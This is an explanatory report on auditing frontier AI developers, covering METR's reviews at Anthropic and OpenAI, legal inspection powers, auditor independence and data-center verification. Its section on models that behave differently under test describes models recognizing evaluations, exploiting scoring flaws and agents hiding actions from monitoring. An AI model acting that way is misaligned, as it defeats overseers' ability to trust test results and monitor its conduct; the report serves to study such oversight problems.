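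Some of the evidence was weaker. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. This figure came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey in May. The estimate of twofold acceleration may also apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure than the judgment needed to choose a good research project.

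The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. The change is small compared with the width of the confidence interval. But he argues that someone who saw only the released models could have explained the data as a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

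METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup of its research from AI, but put it below a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration, although the statement about the factor of 2 was not false.

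Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, a conclusion no outsider could have reached from the public report alone.

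The assessment comes closer to AAL-2 than any other completed in 2026, but only on the question of acceleration, since it did not audit Anthropic's safeguards or the company as a whole. METR also could not establish that its evidence was complete, because it worked from data Anthropic provided and referred to unreleased models by codenames Anthropic had given it. A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's measured progress had roughly doubled in speed. It is less certain how much of that speedup came from AI, because the public cannot check most of the evidence.

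### Why companies redact

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company could remove any non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

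Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, gave two reasons for the redactions: the information was commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what was driving the speedup might show competitors how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could also help malicious actors.

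CNA reports that companies also fear evaluators working inside them could take their secrets to rivals. An auditor with access to several developers is an attractive target for hackers too. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed that they had not reached any sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. A company could reasonably take this as a reason to keep secrets on its own premises, but it is a weaker reason to cut them from a report that METR has already written.

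McCandlish's argument about speeding up competitors is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction hides a useful method or an embarrassing fact. The conclusions that Anthropic let METR publish may also have served Anthropic's interests. They supported the warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the pace of AI, and gave investors evidence, shortly before its planned stock market debut, that its models were improving quickly. METR's criticism of the August risk report is better evidence of METR's independence.

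Redaction matters less when auditors use a settled method. For example, outsiders can accept a count of warheads without seeing them. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two competent auditors might have drawn different conclusions from it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) warns that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra, who took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, points out that companies do not make standardized safety claims for an auditor to confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

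A clean report can give much less assurance to a reader who cannot check the auditors' reasoning. Suppose auditors have an 80 percent chance of seeing the signs of a violation, but the reader thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they would misread those signs as harmless. For that reader, the chance of detection is 60 percent. If the reader first thought a violation 10 percent likely, a clean report lowers that estimate to 4.3 percent, instead of the 2.2 percent it would reach if the reader trusted the auditors to read the signs correctly.

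A second opinion on the audit would help without revealing anything to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors share unredacted reports with a company's board and, in some cases, with regulators. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself. The public would still have to trust others' judgment, but not only that of one organization that needs the company's goodwill.

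### What the embedded-evaluator pledges have produced

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies later joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Turning the promises into contracts was difficult. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, says Anthropic and OpenAI first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On October 14 METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

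The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

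Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public.
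- At the highest tier, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator with this status so far.

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face and others.

METR's new publication rights are better than those it had in the OpenAI pilot, where it could not disclose redactions, and in the 11-week assessment at Anthropic, where the company could redact any non-public information. McCandlish says that the Anthropic assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded evaluators. The pledge itself had mainly produced access at Anthropic by early November, and that access will give outsiders assurance only when METR publishes what it finds.

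According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and will leave some things unreviewed. Other security specialists in the same article welcomed the step.

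Krell is right that six people can only sample a company of this size, but in a year they would do about 50 times as much work as the two researchers who spent three weeks at OpenAI, and they could follow up on what they found. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners. The new arrangement could reach AAL-2, and its continuous presence resembles AAL-3, but it falls short of AAL-3 because METR's access is limited and an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

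OpenAI has moved more slowly. On October 9 it said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the following weeks. By then its relations with evaluators had become part of a public dispute.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

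Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was really dismissed for repeatedly warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, but he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. All three dismissed researchers worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals as an excuse to back away from outside evaluators.

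OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It also repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors.

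Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to discipline someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to discuss the details. But a company that had invented a pretext could also hide it by staying silent. thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, and adds that OpenAI would have endorsed openness toward evaluators whether or not it was sincere.

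The effect on audits depends only partly on who is right. Auditors with full access to a company's systems still need staff to tell them where to look, just as inspectors in Iraq needed informants. An employee who does not know why three colleagues lost their jobs may answer only what an auditor asks. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, but this works only if staff believe that sharing is safe.

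In their open letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. With written rules, employees would know what they can safely discuss with an auditor, and OpenAI could punish a genuine leak without frightening other employees into silence.

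## What legal powers over AI developers would add

The companies that accepted audits in 2026 chose their auditors and negotiated what the auditors could see and publish. A law can take some of those choices away. It can compel a company to disclose documents, undergo an audit or a government test of its models, or let officials into its buildings. Disclosure is the most common requirement, and only one of the powers in the table allows entry.

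| Legal basis | Disclosure | Audit or evaluation | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91–93 (models) | Yes | Yes, by the European Commission or its experts | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a (certain products built on models) | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | From auditors only | No | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission demands | Yes | No | No |
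| White House accord | No | Promised but not compelled | No |

### Europe's powers over models and products

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI in the European Union, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules using three powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as an escalating sequence.

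Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can first demand documents and other information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The company must then provide access to the model, which can include its source code, under *Article 92*. Finally, the Commission can demand changes under Article 93. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

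The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is the same for refusing access to a model as for breaking the rules, so a company that expects an evaluation to reveal a violation may prefer to refuse, unless it thinks the Commission would also take the model off the market.

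The Commission would learn less about a company from an evaluation under Article 92 than METR learns about Anthropic by agreement, because Article 92 gives access to the model rather than to the company's offices and staff. However, the Commission can choose to evaluate any company that sells in Europe, including one that would never invite METR.

The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. One group covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*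 reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 of the AI Act still obliges model developers to answer them.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the Commission did not name the companies it had contacted. Outsiders therefore cannot draw an adverse inference about any company that answers badly. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself. etailment reports that the Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

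The newer power of entry, which the EU added in July 2026, is the closest thing to coercive inspection in AI law. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, and can call in the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

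However, this power applies to AI systems (finished products), not to the models they use. The AI Office supervises products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Officials investigating a chatbot could enter the developer's European office, but not its headquarters in California. They can also inspect remotely, which may matter more for a company that keeps most of its records on servers.

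The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product or model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory is therefore largely outside these powers, though lawyers could argue about where the boundary lies. METR was able to examine this kind of internal use at four companies in its early 2026 pilot because the companies agreed.

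### Required audits in Illinois and optional ones in California

California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. Only Illinois also requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under SB 315, which Illinois enacted in 2026, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

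The framework has to cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it makes sure staff follow the framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the framework must also address risks from the company's own use of its models, so on paper the Illinois audit covers some of the internal activity that the European rules leave out.

The company writes the framework that the auditor checks it against. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, but designs a test that would miss most of the danger. An auditor could correctly report that the company had kept its promise.

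The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost at least $1 million, so a good audit might cost more than the first fine. Bad publicity and the larger fines that follow make a company unlikely to choose the fine over the audit, but fines of this size give it little reason to choose a thorough auditor over a cheap one.

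The Illinois law may help auditors more by protecting employees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update employees monthly on the concerns they report. Employees can also use the attorney general's hotline. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some may find these channels safer than speaking to an auditor in person.

California took a different approach in two laws that its governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set standards by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

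The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from working there for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from being lenient with a future employer.

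Lawmakers also removed the main reward for volunteering for audits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under an early draft of the bill, if an approved body had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. The early draft might have led more companies to agree to audits, but it would also have rewarded them for finding a lenient auditor.

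### Federal demands and the White House accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, can issue a civil investigative demand requiring a company to hand over documents, answer written questions or give testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC sent one to OpenAI in 2023, with questions about data security and false statements by its chatbot. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an FTC official confirmed an investigation across the AI industry in September 2026.

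The FTC's demands can uncover documents that no company would volunteer. But they must concern a possible breach of the laws the FTC enforces, mainly those against unfair competition and unfair or deceptive practices, and none of these laws sets a general safety standard for AI models. The FTC also normally keeps the answers confidential, so they give the public little assurance unless a case follows.

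No court can enforce the White House accord that President Trump and the six companies signed on September 29, 2026, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

A public promise can still have some legal force. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. That gives companies a reason not to lie about audits, but it does not require them to have good ones.

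### Auditors who did not depend on the plants they audited

Under the Illinois law, the company chooses and hires its own auditor. From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required its most polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit, and each factory also chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, selected at random, the researchers made these changes:

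- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff returned to some factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept the old system. To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent independent teams to measure the pollution coming out of the chimneys at factories in both groups.

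Under the old system, Gujarat compelled thousands of readings but gained almost no assurance from them. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Even if every factory they reported as over the limit really was, a factory with a clean report still had about a 56 percent chance of exceeding it.

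Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the particulate limit. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters.

Both groups had the same legal duty and faced the same penalties. Assurance rose because the auditors had less to gain from pleasing the factories and more to fear from a recheck. The regulator's power to punish probably still mattered for emissions, because a factory has little reason to clean up if nobody will act on a truthful report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the rechecks.

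By this standard, the American AI laws do too little to protect auditors' independence. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Even then, the auditor may still want to please the company, which decides whom to hire next year. Illinois screens auditors for conflicts of interest, but this will exclude only those with a stake in the company, not those who hope for repeat business.

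Auditors can depend on companies for more than fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators analyzed the records with a model from the same family as the models that took part in the attack. Providing free access could not have let OpenAI decide METR's findings, but METR might not have been able to afford the work without it.

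A state could copy most of the Gujarat design by charging developers a levy, using it to pay auditors and cover their computing costs, and assigning the auditors itself. Few organizations can audit a frontier developer, so random assignment would make less difference than it did in Gujarat. Rechecks would also be harder. A second team can repeat a measurement at the same chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

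### How American inspectors reached Chinese accounting firms

A government can also use legal power to get its inspectors access in a country where it has no authority. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China cited sovereignty and state secrets as reasons not to let the board fully inspect firms there. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented roughly $300 million of sales.

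Congress responded that December with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If the board could not inspect a company's auditor for three years in a row, American markets would have to stop trading the company's shares. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

In August 2022 Chinese regulators signed an agreement with the board that let American inspectors choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting the Chinese side. The inspectors could see complete audit files and interview the staff who had worked on the audits. They could view some sensitive material, such as personal data, but not take it away, which is a form of managed access. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had received complete access, and this restarted the three-year clock.

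The American inspectors examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In seven, they found serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. These findings show that the inspectors had access to files that reflected badly on the auditors, though they did not prove that the companies' accounts were false.

The case falls between consent and force. No American official could enter a Chinese accounting firm without Beijing's permission, but if Beijing had refused, Chinese companies would have lost their place on the world's largest stock market. Unlike Iraq in the 1990s, China also had a believable promise of relief, because the law stated in advance what would stop the ban, and the board that did the inspections also decided whether it had received enough access.

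In August 2022 PetroChina, China Life and three other state-controlled companies instead announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They may have held real state secrets, or Beijing may not have wanted foreigners to read their files. Either way, the inspections gave no assurance about companies that delisted.

The EU could put similar pressure on AI developers, since it can keep their models out of a large market even though it cannot enter their headquarters. This would work best on companies with many European customers and would have no effect on a government laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

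### Models that behave differently under test

Inspectors with access still need a measurement they can trust. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency could legally demand any test it wanted before the cars went on sale, but university engineers in West Virginia, who had no legal powers, found the problem by measuring emissions while driving.

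More access would also have helped in that case, because an expert who read the car's software could have found the instructions for cheating. An AI model instead consists of billions of numbers that nobody can yet read well enough to predict what it will do. An inspector who seized a complete copy would still have to test it, and the model might detect the test.

Experiments have found evidence that this happens. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by lying or hiding information. In tests, one of them, o3, acted covertly in 13 percent of cases before the training and 0.4 percent after it. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert behavior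 became more common again, so some of the improvement was probably a response to being tested.

A clean test result can give much less assurance if a dangerous model recognizes the test and behaves well during it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a test would expose a dangerous model 80 percent of the time if the model did not recognize it. A clean result would then lower the chance of danger to 2.2 percent. If a dangerous model recognizes the test 70 percent of the time and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 24 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 7.8 percent. Repeating the test will not help much if the model recognizes it every time.

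In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR had deep access to the model but did not consider the resulting figures robust. A court order for the same access would not have solved this problem, which came from the limits of testing.

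Results can also depend on what testers count as success. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks as intended and passes 20 more by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Testers who want to know whether it can do the work should count 50, while those worried about what it could achieve by breaking rules might count 70. Both counts are valid, but a law that set a limit at 60 would permit the model under the first and forbid it under the second.

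Legal powers could still help testers. A regulator could demand the raw text of a model's reasoning, which some developers already show METR by agreement, and search it for remarks about being tested. But a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. The regulator could also ask for earlier versions of the model, to see whether training had removed a bad behavior or only taught the model when to hide it.

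Records of ordinary use partly avoid the problem, because the model has less reason to think anyone is testing it. In its first requests, the AI Office asked how companies monitor released models. From January 2027, Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. This duty covers only incidents the company notices, and agents at OpenAI had a way to hide many of their actions from its monitoring until METR and Redwood Research pointed it out.

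## Checking declared data centers with the owner's agreement

An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends, but the chips it runs on still use electricity and exchange data, and inspectors can measure both. This is one reason proposals for AI treaties focus on hardware.

Suppose two rival governments agree not to train any model with more than 3 million chip-hours of computing, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. One of them declares a data center with 8,000 AI chips in 1,000 servers and says that the chips only run finished models for customers (inference). But the same chips could train a new model, and if they all worked on it, they would reach the limit in about 16 days.

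In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that the declared work happened as described, that the models, data and code meet the rules, that the data center did nothing else, and that nobody has hidden other chips. Only the search for hidden chips takes place away from the declared site.

### Counting chips and sealing servers

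Inspectors can begin by visiting the data center, counting the chips and setting up cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) says this could start immediately. They did the study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to agree on limits to AI. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares the visits to those under the START nuclear treaties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously.

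Inspectors can save labor by checking a sample of chips. If they pick 300 at random from the owner's list and find them all, they can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the listed chips are there. This test can't detect chips that are missing from the list. To find those, inspectors have to pick random positions in the building and compare what is installed there with the list.

Cameras and seals monitor a data center between visits. A seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera shows who did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, reports that the IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

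Counting the chips at a site reveals how many a country has there and how fast the site is growing, which the country's government may want to keep secret. The count does not expose models or customers' data.

A chip could instead show its location without a site visit, by answering signals from servers in known places. If a server receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways and cannot go faster than light. But the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from present chips and use it to fake the location.

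Even a perfect count of the chips doesn't show what they are being used for. An inspector standing beside a server can't see whether it is training a model or running one for customers.

### Checking the hardware for tampering

Some proposals would have AI chips record their own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But inspectors would have to trust chips that a rival government or its suppliers might have altered, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

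Opening a chip may not reveal whether it has been sabotaged. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design from 2026, cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so the sabotage was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

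The design therefore lets each government rely on processors it made itself. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones that do no computing, such as splitters that send the light in a glass fiber down two paths. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, or remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory. This would show that the signals go where the agreement says they should, while revealing very little about the owner's AI chips. The design also requires guards or cameras to watch the equipment constantly, because no existing seal would by itself stop a determined government from tampering.

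### Recording network traffic and re-running the work

Servers send data to one another and to the outside world, and inspectors could copy it by attaching network taps to the cables. But the data includes customers' questions and sometimes the model, so the owner will not let a rival read it.

The proposed solution uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can confirm that it matches the hash, but nobody can practically work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. In the draft design, the check has four steps:

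1. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed computing facility inside the data center.
3. Three small groups of computers check the data and repeat the declared work. The owner trusts one group, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last.
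4. If all three get the same result, the inspectors receive a very short answer, such as confirmation that the sample matched the declaration.

An owner who cannot produce matching data fails the check. If repeating the work gives a different result, the declaration may have been false or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the inspectors have to investigate.

The owner also needs to check that the inspectors' tap sends out only hashes. The design therefore gives the owner a copy of everything that leaves the tap, and the owner calculates the same hashes to compare. A dishonest device could still leak one bit of information each time it gave a wrong answer on purpose, so the two governments would have to agree on how many wrong answers to tolerate.

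*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine learning conference paper, gives only a schematic design for a similar tap. Companies already sell network taps for stock exchanges and telephone networks, but nobody has yet built the filter that would remove hidden messages from the traffic using fixed circuits alone. Engineers are also still testing whether light splitters work on the fastest links in an AI data center. Those links matter most for training, which moves far more data than inference does.

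Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. AI chips do billions of such additions, and the order can depend on how many customers' requests they process together. The owner therefore has to record details such as the number of requests processed together, so that the inspectors' computers can copy them.

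The draft reports exact replays of inference on a small model. In comments on the draft, one critic accepted this for inference but argued that training is harder to sample because each step depends on the one before. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to recognize code and data that a cheater has designed to pass a partial re-run.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors cannot repeat everything a large data center does, so they have to sample. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 servers are breaking the rules, and the inspectors check 50 at random. The chance that they miss all ten is

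(950/1,000) × (949/999) × … × (941/991),

which is about 60 percent. They therefore have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one. To reach 95 percent, they need to check about 260 servers.

| Servers breaking the rules, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | about 260 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 29 |
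| 250 | almost 100% | 11 |

At eight chips per server, the last row represents a violation using 2,000 chips. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with projects of that size, which use thousands of chips for months. A dozen checks would probably find such a project in this data center. Smaller violations matter if the owner can divide a training run among many sites.

The number of checks needed to find a violation depends mostly on the share of servers in violation, and hardly at all on the size of the data center. If 1,000 of 100,000 servers are in violation, about 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors are also more likely to find a violation the longer it lasts. If ten of 1,000 servers are in violation for six months and inspectors check a new sample of 50 every month, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

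These figures assume that the inspectors choose at random and that the owner can't change what they will find. If the owner picks the 50 servers, or learns the choice early enough to remove evidence from them, the chance of detection can fall to zero. Hashes let the inspectors choose after the work is finished, when the owner can no longer alter the record.

The figures also assume that the test always detects a violation. If it detects only half of them, 50 checks have about a 22 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten servers, instead of 40 percent. An observer who initially put the chance of a violation at 10 percent would then lower it only to about 8 percent after a clean result.

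Sampling could also make mathematical proofs practical. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply, without anyone having to see the model's internal numbers or trust the machine that ran it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that in the team's test on a 400-billion-parameter model, making a proof took about 72 times as much computing per chip as ordinary service. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to the owner's computing, and one in 10,000 less than 1 percent.

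FlashProve is still a prototype, and its makers do not promise that their paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. Anthropic says such proofs could help check "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The proofs could show that a data center had done the inference it declared, but not that it had done nothing else, because the owner would not ask for proofs of a secret training run.

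### Accounting for the rest of the data center's time

To find work missing from the records, inspectors can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

Every 30 days, 8,000 chips provide 5.76 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 90 percent of them, an owner who secretly used the other 576,000 would reach the 3 million chip-hour limit in a little over five months. If the inspectors can account for 97 percent, it would take more than 17 months. But an owner with ten such data centers, each with 10 percent of its time unexplained, could reach the limit in 16 days if there were a way to combine them.

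The owner can also exaggerate how long declared work took, for example by recording a six-hour job as ten hours and using the other four for undeclared work. To detect this, inspectors would need a good estimate of how efficiently the chips could have done the job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

Measuring the electricity that chips draw provides a separate check on declared work. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power cable of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. A statistical program built a baseline from recordings of the declared work, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In one test, Kimpson mixed 188 episodes of training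 into declared inference, and the program caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 8,000 chips would produce about 900 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could combine readings or investigate only some alarms, but a cheater might then hide among the false ones. Also, an alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

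The experiment is encouraging but small. It used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not adjusted to evade the detector. Kimpson also reports that earlier systems, which learned from examples of training, had detection rates as low as 43 percent against a disguise this experiment did not include.

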